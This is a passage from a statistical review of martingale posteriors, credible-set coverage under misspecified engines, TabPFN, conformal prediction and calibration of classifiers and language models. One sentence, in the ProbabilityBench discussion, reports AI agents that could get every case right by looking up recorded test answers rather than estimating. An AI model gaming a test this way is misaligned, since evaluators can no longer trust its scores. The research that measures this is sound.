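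### Coverage of a mean in simulations

Frazier and Wang test the formula for a mean with three versions of the normal engine, which use the variance of the data so far, half that variance and twice that variance. The real data come from either a standard normal distribution or a right-skewed gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 2, which has mean 1 and variance 0.5. (The caption of their table gives scale 2, but the results for quantiles fit rate 2.) The nominal 95% sets had the following coverage.

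| Real data | Observations | Variance of the data so far | Half of it | Twice it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 92.0% | 70.5% | 100% |
| Normal | 200 | 95.0% | 74.0% | 100% |
| Normal | 500 | 93.5% | 74.5% | 100% |
| Gamma | 100 | 93.5% | 71.0% | 100% |
| Gamma | 200 | 95.5% | 72.5% | 100% |
| Gamma | 500 | 93.5% | 74.5% | 100% |

The normal engine's credible sets cover the mean about as well for gamma data as for normal data. This contradicts the strongest statement in the paper's abstract, that inferences will not be calibrated unless the engine in some sense contains the true distribution. For inference about the mean, an engine with the right mean and variance was enough. The paper's conclusion gives a more careful requirement, that the engine capture the target quantity and the local fluctuations that drive its variance.

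With half the variance, the formula predicts 83% coverage, but the simulations gave 70 to 75%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because all six results fall short by more than the standard error of about three percentage points. That standard error assumes 200 simulated datasets. The paper mentions 500, but one of the results is 70.5%, which is possible with 200 datasets and impossible with 500, where it would mean 352.5 datasets.

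Frazier and Wang do not explain the gap. The following calculation, which is not theirs, accounts for it if the engine halves its current variance at every step. The formula assumes an engine variance that stays the same throughout the run. Here each imagined value has only half the scatter needed to keep the variance of the dataset steady. One more value multiplies that variance by about 1 − 1/(2t), so after t values it has fallen from its starting value s² to about s²√(n/t). The engine draws with half of this. The variance of the final average is then the sum, over t from n onwards, of

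(1/t²) · (s²/2) · √(n/t),

which is about s²/(3n). The posterior variance is a third of the correct one instead of a half, and the coverage is 2Φ(1.96/√3) − 1, or 74%.

The engine with doubled variance has the opposite problem. The variance of the dataset grows in proportion to t, so the variances of the moves shrink only like 1/t and their sum is infinite. The posterior therefore has no limit, and the credible set keeps widening as the run gets longer. The 100% in the table is the coverage of a set that was still growing when the simulation stopped. If the error had only doubled the posterior variance, coverage would have been 99.4%. A small systematic error in a one-step prediction can make the credible set too narrow or too wide by more than the size of the error suggests, because each later prediction uses the earlier draws as data.

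### Medians and upper quantiles

For the q-quantile, the value below which a share q of the distribution lies, Frazier and Wang give the large-sample posterior variance as

q(1 − q) / (n · f²),

where f is the engine's probability density at its own q-quantile. The sampling variance of an ordinary sample quantile has the same form, with the true density at the true quantile. If an engine has the right quantile but twice the true density there, its posterior standard deviation is half what it should be, and coverage is 67%. Densities are low in the tails, where a small absolute error in f is a large relative one, so extreme quantiles are the hardest to cover.

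The formula applies to engines whose long-run distribution varies as freely as a sample's, such as the Bayesian bootstrap, but not to the normal engine. The median of a normal distribution is its mean, so the posterior variance for the median is v/n, while the formula gives 1.57 times that. On normal data the formula would imply 98.6% coverage of the median, but coverage in Frazier and Wang's simulations was between 91.5% and 95.5%.

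The normal engine gets the median of gamma data badly wrong, placing it at the mean, 1.00, when the true median is 0.84. The gap is 0.23 standard deviations of a single observation, and it does not shrink with more data. The median time for the eleven-stage job had the same problem with a smaller gap, and the previous section's formula for coverage of a target applies here too.

For the 95% quantile, the engine's credible set is too narrow as well as biased. The true quantile is 2.37 and the engine's is 2.16. The engine estimates the quantile as the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. In skewed data, the sample standard deviation varies a lot and tends to be high when the mean is high. A normal engine reproduces neither effect, so its posterior variance is only 35% of the true sampling variance. Even without the bias, coverage would be 75%. The table compares the simulations with these calculations,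 which are not in the paper.

| Observations | Median, simulated | Median, calculated | 95% quantile, simulated | 95% quantile, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47.5% | 38% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 200 | 10.5% | 10% | 36.0% | 32% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 8% |

The one large difference, for the median at 100 observations, comes from the length of the runs. Frazier and Wang added 1,000 imagined values to the 100 real ones, so an eleventh of the completed dataset was still real and pulled the median towards the truth. The calculation gives 45% with their measured bias of 0.147 instead of 0.161.

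The same engine and data gave about 95% coverage for the mean, so coverage depends on the target quantity as well as the engine. Frazier and Wang propose a diagnostic that compares the engine's draws with the real data, and conjecture that a double bootstrap could restore at least conservative coverage.

### An engine built for quantiles

An obvious remedy is an engine designed for quantiles, such as the one Fong and Yiu (2024) propose in *Bayesian Quantile Estimation and Regression with Martingale Posteriors*. It estimates the whole quantile curve without assuming a shape for the distribution. To draw an imagined observation, it picks a level between 0 and 1 at random and takes the curve's value at that level.

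Each draw then adjusts the curve. Apart from some smoothing, a draw above the current u-quantile raises it by u · a/t, and a draw below lowers it by (1 − u) · a/t, where the constant a is the learning rate. A draw lies above the u-quantile with probability 1 − u, so the moves cancel on average and the curve is a martingale. The variance of one move is a²u(1 − u)/t², so the posterior variance is about a²u(1 − u)/n.

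For this to match the sampling variance of a quantile, a should equal 1 divided by the true density at the u-quantile. That value depends on the quantile, but a is a single number. Fong and Yiu choose a to give the right width for the mean, which makes it √12 (about 3.46) times the standard deviation. This is correct at every quantile of a uniform distribution. For a standard normal distribution, a should be 2.5 at the median and 9.7 at the 95% quantile, so the posterior is 38% too wide at the median and about a third of the proper width at the 95% quantile. From the width alone, we would expect coverage of about 99% at the median and 52% at the 95% quantile.

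Frazier and Wang's simulations of this method gave the following coverage, with average bias in brackets. A faster approximation to the same posterior, also by Fong and Yiu, did no better in the tail.

| Quantile | Observations | Normal data | Gamma data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 98.0% (−0.01) | 100% (0.02) |
| Median | 200 | 96.0% (−0.01) | 98.0% (0.00) |
| Median | 500 | 98.0% (0.00) | 100% (0.01) |
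| 95% | 100 | 26.5% (0.27) | 5.0% (0.71) |
| 95% | 200 | 12.0% (0.36) | 2.0% (0.82) |
| 95% | 500 | 2.5% (0.38) | 0.0% (1.47) |

For the median of gamma data, this engine fixes the normal engine's failure. At the 95% quantile it does much worse, even on normal data, and the width of its credible sets only partly explains this. The sets are also centred in the wrong place, and the bias grows with the sample size. Frazier and Wang ruled out short runs as the cause because the paths had converged. They attribute the problem to the estimate from which resampling starts, because estimates of extreme quantiles are noisy and often biased, and a martingale stays on average where it began.

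Fong and Yiu's recommendations suggest why the bias grows. In their simulation, the initial curve is a straight line from the smallest observation to the largest, which suits bounded data. In gamma samples, however, the largest observation keeps rising with the sample size, and the line would put the 95% quantile too high by about 1.1 with 100 observations and by almost 2 with 500. If Frazier and Wang started the curve this way, the bias they measured is what remained of this error after the real data had partly corrected it.

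The correction is slow because the learning rate is too low. Fong and Yiu's proof that the estimate approaches the truth at nearly the usual rate requires a to exceed half the steepest slope of the true quantile curve. The slope at any level is 1 divided by the density at that quantile. At the 95% quantile of a standard normal distribution, half the slope is 4.8, which is above the recommended a of 3.46. Raising a would speed up the correction but also make the credible sets for central quantiles even wider.

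These results are consistent with Fong and Yiu's theorems. Frazier and Wang note that Fong and Yiu's proof that the posterior concentrates on the true quantile curve assumes the curve's slope has an upper limit. This rules out the normal and gamma distributions, whose curves become infinitely steep at the upper end. Fong and Yiu had also seen a milder form of the problem in a bounded example that meets the assumption, where their intervals were too wide for central quantiles and seemed too narrow near the ends. The slope of the true curve in that example runs from 0.2 to 4.5, while their rule gives an a of about 1. They call this an inherent limitation of a single learning rate and suggest one that varies with the quantile. But setting it requires a separate estimate of the density, which is hard to get in the tails, where it is most needed.

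## Four views on whether the fault carries over to AI systems

The engines described so far were simple distributions that an analyst chose by hand, such as the normal or the Poisson. A tabular foundation model or a language model (a network trained to predict the next piece of a text) is also a prediction rule, but it has learned from far more data than any analyst could look at. Statisticians disagree about how much difference this makes. Few of them write about AI systems in general, so some of the arguments below apply to those systems only by extension.

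### No trained engine contains the truth

Frazier and Wang's theorems apply equally to normal distributions and neural networks. If the engine's long-run predictions differ from the true distribution, the posterior may still be centered on the right value, but nothing guarantees the coverage of its credible sets. Frazier and Wang think calibrated inference is unlikely when the data are complicated, or when the target is something like a quantile or a model parameter. They think the most likely remedy is an engine rich enough to match the true distribution as data accumulate.

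Frazier and Wang do not discuss AI systems in general, so applying their conclusion to such systems is an inference. TabPFN illustrates the argument. Its developers trained it on synthetic tables generated mainly from structural causal models (systems of equations in which some variables cause others) and from neural networks with random weights. Hospitals and factories do not produce data in this way. Even if they did, a finite network trained for a finite time only approximates the best possible predictions, and nothing in the training makes its errors cancel for the particular quantity a user later asks about.

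Good predictive scores are weak evidence against this worry. Developers train such networks to reduce log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to what happened. Suppose the data are normal with standard deviation 1, and a network's predictions are centred 0.1 too high however much data it receives. Its average log loss is only 0.005 above the minimum, which is easy to miss when comparing networks. But in the example of the eleven-stage job, a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation was enough to make a 95% set miss the target almost every time with 2,500 observations.

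### Varied training may be enough

Frazier also co-wrote one of the most direct arguments for optimism, *TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2026), which uses TabPFN for predictive resampling. They create each imagined row of a table by copying the input columns from a randomly chosen earlier row and drawing the outcome from TabPFN. After about 500 imagined rows, they fit, say, a linear regression to the real and imagined rows together and store the coefficients. These coefficients need not correspond to anything inside the network, because the user defines them by a loss function, such as the squared error of a straight line.

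They trust TabPFN mainly because of how it was trained. To make each synthetic dataset, the developers drew a data-generating process from a prior, then drew data from that process. On such datasets, Bayesian predictions, which average over all the candidate processes weighted by posterior probability, have the lowest average log loss. Training therefore pushes the network towards Bayesian prediction with a very broad prior, whereas an analyst who writes down a single likelihood considers only one narrow family of processes. On this view, the network doesn't have to contain the true process, as long as it is right about the features that matter for the target quantity.

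If a network's predictions have the right centre but half the right variance, its log loss is 0.15 above the minimum, about thirty times the penalty for the shifted centre in the previous example. Training should remove an error of that size fairly easily, at least on data like the training data.

TabPFN breaks the martingale condition, and querying it thousands of times is slow. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (Nagler and Rügamer, 2025) therefore uses the network only for the first prediction and then switches to an updating rule that satisfies the condition. Ng and colleagues use TabPFN throughout, although they find that it also seems to violate Battiston and Cappello's weaker condition. Their posteriors still stabilized and had close to nominal coverage in most tests, so they conclude that the known sufficient conditions are stricter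 than necessary.

This conclusion answers only part of the pessimistic argument. The conditions guarantee only that a posterior exists, so relaxing them removes an objection to using TabPFN at all but doesn't show that its coverage is good. Any argument for good coverage has to rely on the varied training and on tests.

Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, weaken the conditions further. A Bayes-filtered transformer is any transformer trained on data from the two-step process, so TabPFN is one. The drift is the average change in the engine's prediction after one more observation, if that observation is drawn from the engine's own prediction. A martingale has no drift. Earlier relaxations allowed drift if the absolute values had a finite sum, but Fortini and colleagues let positive and negative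 drifts cancel, and require only that the sum of all remaining drifts go to zero.

Under this and some further conditions, they prove a formula for the posterior that needs no imagined data. Let g_k be the engine's predicted probability of an event after k observations. For large n, the posterior of the value to which the predictions converge is approximately

Normal( g_n, V_n/n ), where V_n is the average over k of k²(g_k − g_{k−1})².

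In coin tossing, the prediction moves at toss k by about 1/k of the difference between the outcome and the previous prediction. Multiplying the squared move by k² gives the square of that difference, which averages θ(1 − θ). Dividing this average by n gives the usual variance of an estimated proportion.

The formula may work better than resampling when the engine is wrong, because its updates come from real observations. In the museum example, the Poisson engine's predicted mean moves by 1/k of the difference between the real count and the previous average. If we apply the formula to the predicted mean, V_n is about 80, the true variance, instead of the engine's 20. The 95% set then covers the mean about 95% of the time, compared with 67% for predictive resampling. This calculation is not in the paper, and the theorem doesn't guarantee the result, because it assumes that the data follow the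 engine's own predictions. Frazier and Wang also complain that Fortini and colleagues don't discuss how a wrong engine affects the inferences. The formula doesn't change the centre of the set, which still comes from the engine.

Fortini and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as computing power grows, because developers will be able to train networks closer to the Bayesian ideal. In their small example, a transformer trained on coin tosses for 600 steps still had visible drift bias, while one trained for 50,000 steps came closer to meeting the conditions. They did not test the conditions on TabPFN. Simulation noise had overwhelmed an earlier attempt to check stricter conditions on that model.

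Some evidence also suggests that variety in training matters. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) applies predictive resampling to small transformers trained on problems with known posteriors. After 32 coin tosses with five heads, a transformer trained on coins of every possible bias yielded nearly the exact posterior. Other researchers had found that a transformer trained on only a few tasks predicts as though those were the only tasks possible. With enough tasks, it starts to predict as though any task from the underlying continuous distribution could occur, even though a prior limited to the training tasks would give a lower training loss. Aswadi and colleagues find the same shift in the posteriors. But at intermediate levels of variety, longer training can move the network back towards the tasks it has memorised, so that it resembles an analyst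 whose prior gives no probability to the truth.

Ng and colleagues do not extend their optimism to language models. A language model's predictions change with the order of the examples in its input, and its developers trained it to predict text rather than to approximate Bayesian predictions for tabular data. Even for tabular data, Ng and colleagues regard a purpose-built Bayesian model as the gold standard when a correct one is available, and they warn that their method can have low coverage in classification problems with few observations per coefficient.

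### Coverage can come from outside the model

If we can measure how often a system's sets contain the correct answer, we can adjust them until they do so at the stated rate. It then matters much less whether the underlying predictive model is right. Two groups of methods use this idea.

Syring and Martin (2018), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, multiply the log-likelihood by a number ω and tune ω until the credible sets reach nominal coverage on datasets resampled from the original one. They call earlier proposals for choosing ω reasonable but note that these did not guarantee coverage. In the simple case where a normal model assumes variance σ² but the true variance is ψ², a single value, ω = σ²/ψ², gives credible sets for the mean the right width at every nominal level. In the museum example, ω is 20/80, the factor of one quarter found earlier, and the analyst can find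 it without knowing that visitors come in groups.

For this adjustment, Syring and Martin require the posterior to concentrate on the target quantity, a condition they consider necessary for a credible set to mean anything. They add that with several parameters, the adjusted set will generally be too wide in some direction.

A prediction interval can achieve its stated coverage even if its centre is wrong. Conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the next outcome with at least the stated probability, provided only that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new observation is then equally likely to have any rank when we order all the observations by how badly they fit the model. A poor model yields sets that are too wide to be very useful, but they still contain the outcome at least as often as stated.

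Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, combine this guarantee with Bayesian models. A pragmatic Bayesian can report the usual Bayesian intervals, which they describe as coherent subjective beliefs, alongside intervals that carry the guarantee. A large difference between the two suggests that something is wrong with the model. They also adapt the guarantee to grouped data, such as exam results from several schools, where pupils are exchangeable within a school but not between schools.

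Neither paper is about AI systems, but the approach suits them because it treats the predictor as a black box. A hospital could calibrate a diagnostic network using only its outputs and a set of patients with known diagnoses. The conformal guarantee would apply to the next patient's diagnosis, on average over patients. It would not apply to a fixed quantity such as the true effect of a treatment, and it would no longer hold if new patients differed systematically from those in the calibration set.

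### Coverage is the wrong test

Some statisticians object to judging credible sets by coverage, for two reasons. The first is that a credible set was never meant to have coverage, because it starts from the data actually observed. A doctor with one patient's test results wants to know what to believe given those results, not how often the same method would succeed with results the patient did not have. The second reason goes further and comes from Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of subjective probability. Fong and colleagues recount that he regarded parameters as metaphysical, so that probability statements should be only about things we can observe. On this view, a credible set that follows coherently from someone's beliefs is a correct statement of those beliefs, whatever its coverage.

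#### Dawid's theorem

Dawid proved in 1982 that coherence also commits a forecaster to a strong belief about frequencies. Consider a forecaster who gives a probability for rain each day and learns the outcome before giving the next one. Now select some of the days by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome, such as all days with a forecast close to 30%. Let p_k be the share of the selected days up to day k on which it rained, and f_k the average forecast for those days. If the selection never runs out of days, then

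p_k − f_k → 0 with probability 1,

where the probability is the forecaster's own. A coherent forecaster is therefore certain of being calibrated in the long run.

The proof doesn't depend on any facts about the weather. According to the forecaster's probabilities, the error on each day (1 if it rains and 0 if not, minus the forecast) has an average of zero given everything known beforehand, and a variance of at most 1/4. If we divide the error on the first selected day by 1, on the second by 2, and so on, the variances of these scaled errors add up to at most (1/4)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41. Because this total is finite, the sum of the scaled errors converges, which implies that the average of the unscaled errors converges to zero.

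The theorem also covers interval forecasts, such as a 75% interval for tomorrow's highest temperature in Denver. In a related example, the forecaster names a median for each day's highest temperature, and 80% of the temperatures turn out to be above it. According to the forecaster, these outcomes are like independent tosses of a fair coin, so the chance of 80 or more such days in 100 is about one in two billion. A coherent forecaster who has seen this happen still gives a probability of one half that tomorrow's temperature will be above the median. Dawid shows that changing the forecasts to match the record, though it seems sensible, is incoherent, because the original forecasts were supposed to take the record into account already.

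A coherent forecaster's confidence in its own calibration is therefore no evidence that it is calibrated. Similarly, if an AI system followed Bayes' rule exactly, its own probabilities would imply that 95% of its 95% statements were right, whether or not they were.

Dawid did not think this was a serious problem for constructed systems, such as a program for medical diagnosis. People use such a program tentatively, and modify or discard it when its predictions clearly conflict with reality. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities the same way, even though doing so is incoherent. He took the theorem as a reason to doubt that coherence alone is enough for judging beliefs.

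Joseph Kadane, commenting on the paper, was less troubled. Coherence is a very mild requirement, met even by someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. Kadane thought it reasonable to be certain about the infinitely distant future, by which time one expects to have learned everything that can be learned about tomorrow's rain. He also pointed out that no finite record can contradict a statement about a limit. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) adds that the result depends on feedback, since an assessor who does not learn the outcomes does not always expect to be calibrated.

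Dawid doubted, but did not rule out, that a forecaster's coherent probabilities could include a check on their own record that removed any risk of miscalibration. Oakes proved this impossible in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985). Anyone who wants stated probabilities to match observed frequencies therefore needs a check from outside the forecaster's own probabilities.

#### Freedman's objection

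The other argument is compatible with judging credible sets by frequencies, but concerns what the sets should cover. The statistician David Freedman made it in 2006 against the sandwich variance, in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"*. If a model is nearly correct, so are its usual standard errors, and the sandwich variance hardly helps. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich variance may correct the standard errors, but the parameters are probably meaningless, except perhaps as descriptive statistics. The correction also does nothing about bias, which may be large. The same objection to credible sets is that 95% coverage of a wrong model's best-fitting value may be useless.

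King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, take a similar position. They argue that if the sandwich variance differs clearly from the usual one, the analyst has evidence that the model is wrong, and that assuming the error affects only the variance "requires considerable optimism". Even if that assumption holds for one quantity, the model will still give biased estimates of most others. Andrew Gelman, in *A debate about robust standard errors* (2017), sees little value in robust standard errors and prefers to model clustering and unequal variances directly.

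In the museum example, the Poisson model's parameter is still meaningful, since it is the mean number of visitors per hour, and the sandwich variance gives it a correct interval. But if the museum wants to know how often more than 30 visitors arrive in an hour, the model's estimate is 1.3% of hours and the true figure is 13%, so an accurate interval around that estimate would be useless. Gelman's approach, which here would mean modelling the groups, would fix both problems, but only if the analyst knew or guessed that visitors come in groups.

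*Models as Approximations II*, by Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), offers a reply to this kind of objection. They define the target quantity from the true distribution, whatever that is, and use the model only to suggest what to estimate. For example, the slope of a regression line is the slope of the straight line that minimises the average squared error, which exists even if the true relationship is curved. Their *Models as Approximations I* (2014) explains that sandwich standard errors are correct for this slope in large samples.

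Buja and colleagues separate the question of whether a quantity is well defined from the question of whether it is useful. Suppose y is exactly x². The best-fitting line has a slope of 1 if x is uniform between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 if x is uniform between 1 and 2. Each slope correctly summarizes its own population but tells us little about the other. They call a target well specified when it does not depend on the distribution of x in this way. They therefore concede part of Freedman's point, since a target that fails this condition is a descriptive statistic. But they do answer the claim that a wrong model leaves nothing worth covering, provided that the analyst chooses the target for its own sake and not because the model has a parameter for it.

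### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement arises because the views concern different kinds of confidence statements. Frazier and Wang's theorems concern fixed quantities, so they do not apply directly to predictions of the next outcome, which conformal prediction addresses, or to the probability of an event, such as a chatbot's "80% sure".

For fixed quantities, the accuracy of the engine matters most. Frazier and Wang agree with Ng and colleagues that an engine can yield good coverage if it is accurate in the features that matter for the target. They disagree on how often a trained network will be that accurate. Measurements can settle this, but the answer may well vary with the target, as it did when the normal engine covered the mean of skewed data but not the upper quantile.

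Both sides also assume that the reported uncertainty comes from a posterior, or at least from the engine's predictions. A language model that prints "95% confident" may have produced the number in some other way. If so, the coverage formulas would not apply to it, and no one could defend it as a coherent statement of belief.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether outside data are available. A weather service gets a new outcome every day and can use it to correct its forecasts, even if nobody understands the engine. For the long-run effect of a new drug, or a question nobody has yet answered, there may be no comparable cases with known answers, and coverage then depends on the engine's accuracy.

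## Whether the report concerns an unknown quantity, the next outcome or an event

A model can be accurate enough for one kind of report and not for another, because different reports depend on different features of the data. Suppose an education ministry tests 20 pupils in each of 50 schools to estimate the national average score. Scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Schools differ, so the scores of two pupils at the same school have a correlation of 0.2, but the analyst treats all 1,000 scores as independent.

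### Right about a pupil, wrong about the average

A correlation of 0.2 means that a fifth of the variance in scores lies between schools and four fifths within them. The sample average therefore has variance 0.2/50 + 0.8/1,000, or 0.0048. The analyst's model gives 1/1,000, which is too small by a factor of 4.8. By the coverage rule, its 95% credible set for the national average covers the true value only 63% of the time. As with the museum's groups of visitors, the observations are not independent, and the 1,000 scores estimate the average about as precisely as 208 independent scores would.

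The analyst can use the same model to predict the score of one pupil at a school outside the sample. The prediction error consists of the pupil's distance from the national average, with variance 1, and the error in the estimated average, with variance 0.0048. The total variance is 1.0048, but the model gives 1.001, and its 95% prediction interval covers 95.0% of such pupils. The model also gives the right probability, 16%, that the pupil scores more than one standard deviation above the average.

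Testing more pupils at the same schools widens the gap in coverage between the credible set and the prediction interval. With 200 pupils from each school, the model understates the variance of the average by a factor of 40.8, and the credible set's coverage is 24%, while the prediction interval's is still 95%.

Some predictions fail too. If the analyst predicts the average score of 20 pupils at a new school, the true variance around the national average is 0.2 + 0.8/20, or 0.24, but the model gives 0.05. The true variance is again 4.8 times the model's, so coverage is again 63%. Averaging mostly cancels the pupils' individual differences but not the influence of their school. The model goes wrong whenever the report combines outcomes that share an influence the model leaves out.

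The 95% for single pupils is an average over schools. The interval contains 97% of pupils at a school exactly on the national average, but only 88% at a school whose average is two standard deviations above that of other schools. The conformal guarantee is also only an average, as Stanton, Maddox and Wilson stress in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2023). Fong and Holmes note that extending their grouped version to schools outside the sample would require stronger assumptions. In this example the prediction works for new schools because they come from the same population as the 50 in the sample.

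### Right about the average, wrong about the next outcome

The opposite can happen when the model assumes the wrong shape for the distribution of outcomes. Suppose 85% of a commuter's journeys take about 30 minutes, and the other 15% take about 60 because of a missed connection. Within each group, the standard deviation is one minute. An analyst fits a normal model with a free variance to 1,000 independent journeys.

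The fitted mean is about 34.5 minutes and the standard deviation is 10.8. The credible set for the mean extends 40 seconds to either side and has 95% coverage, because the model has the right variance. But the 95% prediction interval, from 13 to 56 minutes, contains the ordinary journeys and almost none of the delayed ones, so it covers only 85% of journeys. Under the model, the probability of a journey longer than 50 minutes is 7.5%, half the true figure.

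| Report | Pupils | Journeys |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of a 95% credible set for the mean | 63% | 95% |
| Coverage of a 95% prediction interval for one new outcome | 95% | 85% |
| Coverage of a 95% interval for the average of 20 new outcomes | 63% | 96% |
| Stated and true probability of a high outcome | 16% and 16% | 7.5% and 15% |

In the first row, a new outcome plays no part. In the third, the 20 pupils attend one new school.

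A model's prediction intervals can also have nearly the right coverage at one nominal level and the wrong coverage at another. If the analyst fits a normal model to the exponential waiting times from earlier, the 95% interval covers 94.8% of new waiting times, but the 80% interval covers 90%. The close match at 95% is a coincidence of the distribution's shape, and every waiting time outside that interval is above its upper limit.

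Conformal prediction would restore the coverage by widening the interval for the next journey to about 9 to 60 minutes, but it would not show why the interval is wide. Stanton and colleagues point out that conformal sets concern observable outcomes and so cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

### Why training on log loss rewards event calibration

Developers train most classifiers and language models to reduce log loss. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 80% to many cases, and the event happens in 70% of them. Its average log loss on these cases is 0.639. Changing every 80% to 70% would lower it to 0.611. This change requires no new information about individual cases, and training pushes the network toward it because it reduces the loss.

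The same holds for any proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. Squared loss, the squared difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and the stated probability, is another example. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, consider losses for which the true probability is the only minimum. They prove that a predictor has perfect event calibration exactly when no relabelling of its probabilities would lower its expected loss. A relabelling can depend only on the stated probability, not on the case behind it, so a predictor can meet this condition and still be far from the best possible.

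Real networks can meet it only approximately, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version with error bounds. They measure calibration error by averaging

(outcome − stated probability) · η(stated probability),

where η takes values between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than the stated probability does. The calibration error is the largest average that any such η gives. For a forecaster who always gives a fair coin a 60% chance of heads, it is 0.10.

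Now let the gap be the largest reduction in expected squared loss from a relabelling whose adjustments also change no faster than the stated probability. Then

(calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 2 · (calibration error).

For the coin, changing 60% to 50% lowers the squared loss by 0.01, which is exactly the lower limit. For log loss, the relabelling acts on the log odds, and the calibration error is at most √(gap/2). So if no smooth relabelling of this kind could lower the log loss by more than 0.005, the calibration error is at most 0.05.

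The result covers yes-or-no outcomes and requires the gap to be small. It uses the expected loss on the whole population, so a low loss on the training data is not enough. Logistic regression minimises log loss but can still fail to meet this condition. In an example from the paper, half the cases are negative, with x uniform between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with x uniform between −1 and 3. The true probability that a case is positive is 0 for x below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression fits only a smooth S-shaped curve. By calculation, cases to which the best curve gives 75% turn out positive half the time, and cases to which it gives 90% are always positive. Relabelling the predictions would lower the loss, but they would no longer follow a logistic curve in x.

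A deep network can represent such a relabelling with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect a well-trained one to have learned it. They prove this for an idealised procedure that minimises squared loss plus λ times the network's complexity. If relabelling raises complexity by at most one unit, the calibration error is at most √λ. They stress that extending this result to real training is heuristic. Earlier image classifiers were often badly calibrated, and Błasiok and colleagues attribute this to fitting small training sets so closely that the training loss stopped tracking the loss on new data.

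The gap does seem small for language models. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) recalibrated 45 open checkpoints and lowered their log loss by less than 0.34%. The recalibrated probabilities are for the next piece of text, not percentages that a model writes in its answer.

### Small groups and changed data

A network can be calibrated over all cases and still be wrong about particular groups. Suppose it gives many patients a 70% probability and is right on average, but the true frequency is 50% in a group that makes up 1% of them. Replacing 70% with another number for all these patients could help the group only by making the predictions worse for the rest. Training could still teach the network to recognise the group, but this would lower the average log loss over all the patients given 70% by only 0.0009, so training only weakly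 favours it.

Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a chosen list. Błasiok and colleagues cite a proof that minimising squared loss over large enough networks achieves this for groups that smaller networks can pick out. Multicalibration is hard to check because each group has fewer cases than the full dataset. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built simulated tasks in which they know every true probability. When they estimated multicalibration error from sampled outcomes in two of these tasks, even the true probabilities had a nonzero estimated error, due entirely to chance.

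Event calibration is also specific to a population. Suppose half the patients at a clinic have a disease, and a well-calibrated network gives some of them a 70% chance of having it. The hospital then uses the network for screening, where one person in ten has the disease. If the disease produces the same symptoms as before, only 21% of the people given a 70% chance now have it. The new population multiplies the odds by one ninth, and the network's output won't reflect this unless someone supplies the new disease rate or retrains the network.

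### The distance from the true probability

Even perfect event calibration, in every group on the list and on unchanged data, does not show how close a stated probability is to the true one. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a predictor that assigns a coin a 50% chance of heads. The coin may be fair, or it may be one of two kinds that the predictor cannot tell apart, with, say, a 90% and a 10% chance of heads. Half the tosses land heads in both cases, so event calibration is perfect, but in the second case every stated probability is wrong by 40 percentage points.

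Ordinary test data cannot distinguish these cases if each coin appears once. For a single outcome, the average squared error of a stated probability q is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²,

where p is the true probability. The first term is aleatoric and the second is the squared distance that we want to know, but the data reveal only their sum. For the fair coin the sum is 0.25 + 0, and for the biased coins it is 0.09 + 0.16.

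Dai and colleagues avoid the problem by simulating data with known probabilities. In one task, a memo describes a company's industry, debts and customers but omits some of the factors that decide whether it will default. Because the simulation specifies how often each combination of factors occurs, they can calculate the exact probability of default given a memo, 12.3% in one case, and compare a model's answer with it. A predictor that always gave the overall default rate would be perfectly calibrated, but its distance from the true probabilities would equal all the information the memo gives about default.

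Dai and colleagues also gave AI agents access to the recorded test answers. Agents could get every case right by looking these up, but the same predictions scored against the true probabilities were less accurate than the best achievable from the memos.

### Predicting pairs

Johnson and colleagues solve the problem for real data by collecting two independent outcomes for each case. They train the model to predict the first outcome, then show it that outcome and let it predict the second. The first outcome is useful only if the model doesn't already have the true probability, in which case a good predictor will use it. They call this cheating, by analogy with a student who looks at a neighbour's answer.

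For a fair coin, the chance of heads on the second toss is 50% whatever the first toss was. For a coin that is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of heads, both tosses land heads with probability (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 0.41. After one head, the chance of another is therefore 0.41/0.5, or 82%. The variance of the true probability around the stated one is

V = (stated probability) · (probability after seeing the event once − stated probability).

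For the biased coins this is 0.5 · (0.82 − 0.5), or 0.16, which is the square of the 40-point error.

The same applies to the schools. Data on two pupils from the same school show how much of the variance is due to the school, whereas data on one pupil from each school would show only the total variance.

A predictor is second-order calibrated if, among cases it does not distinguish, its stated probability equals the average true probability and its stated variance equals the variance of the true probabilities. Johnson and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary event calibration for pairs of outcomes from the same case. If a case has true probability p, two independent outcomes are both positive with probability p², so calibration on pairs gives the right average of p², and subtracting the square of the average p gives the variance. A developer can therefore train for second-order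 calibration with ordinary log loss if the network is flexible enough and has enough paired data.

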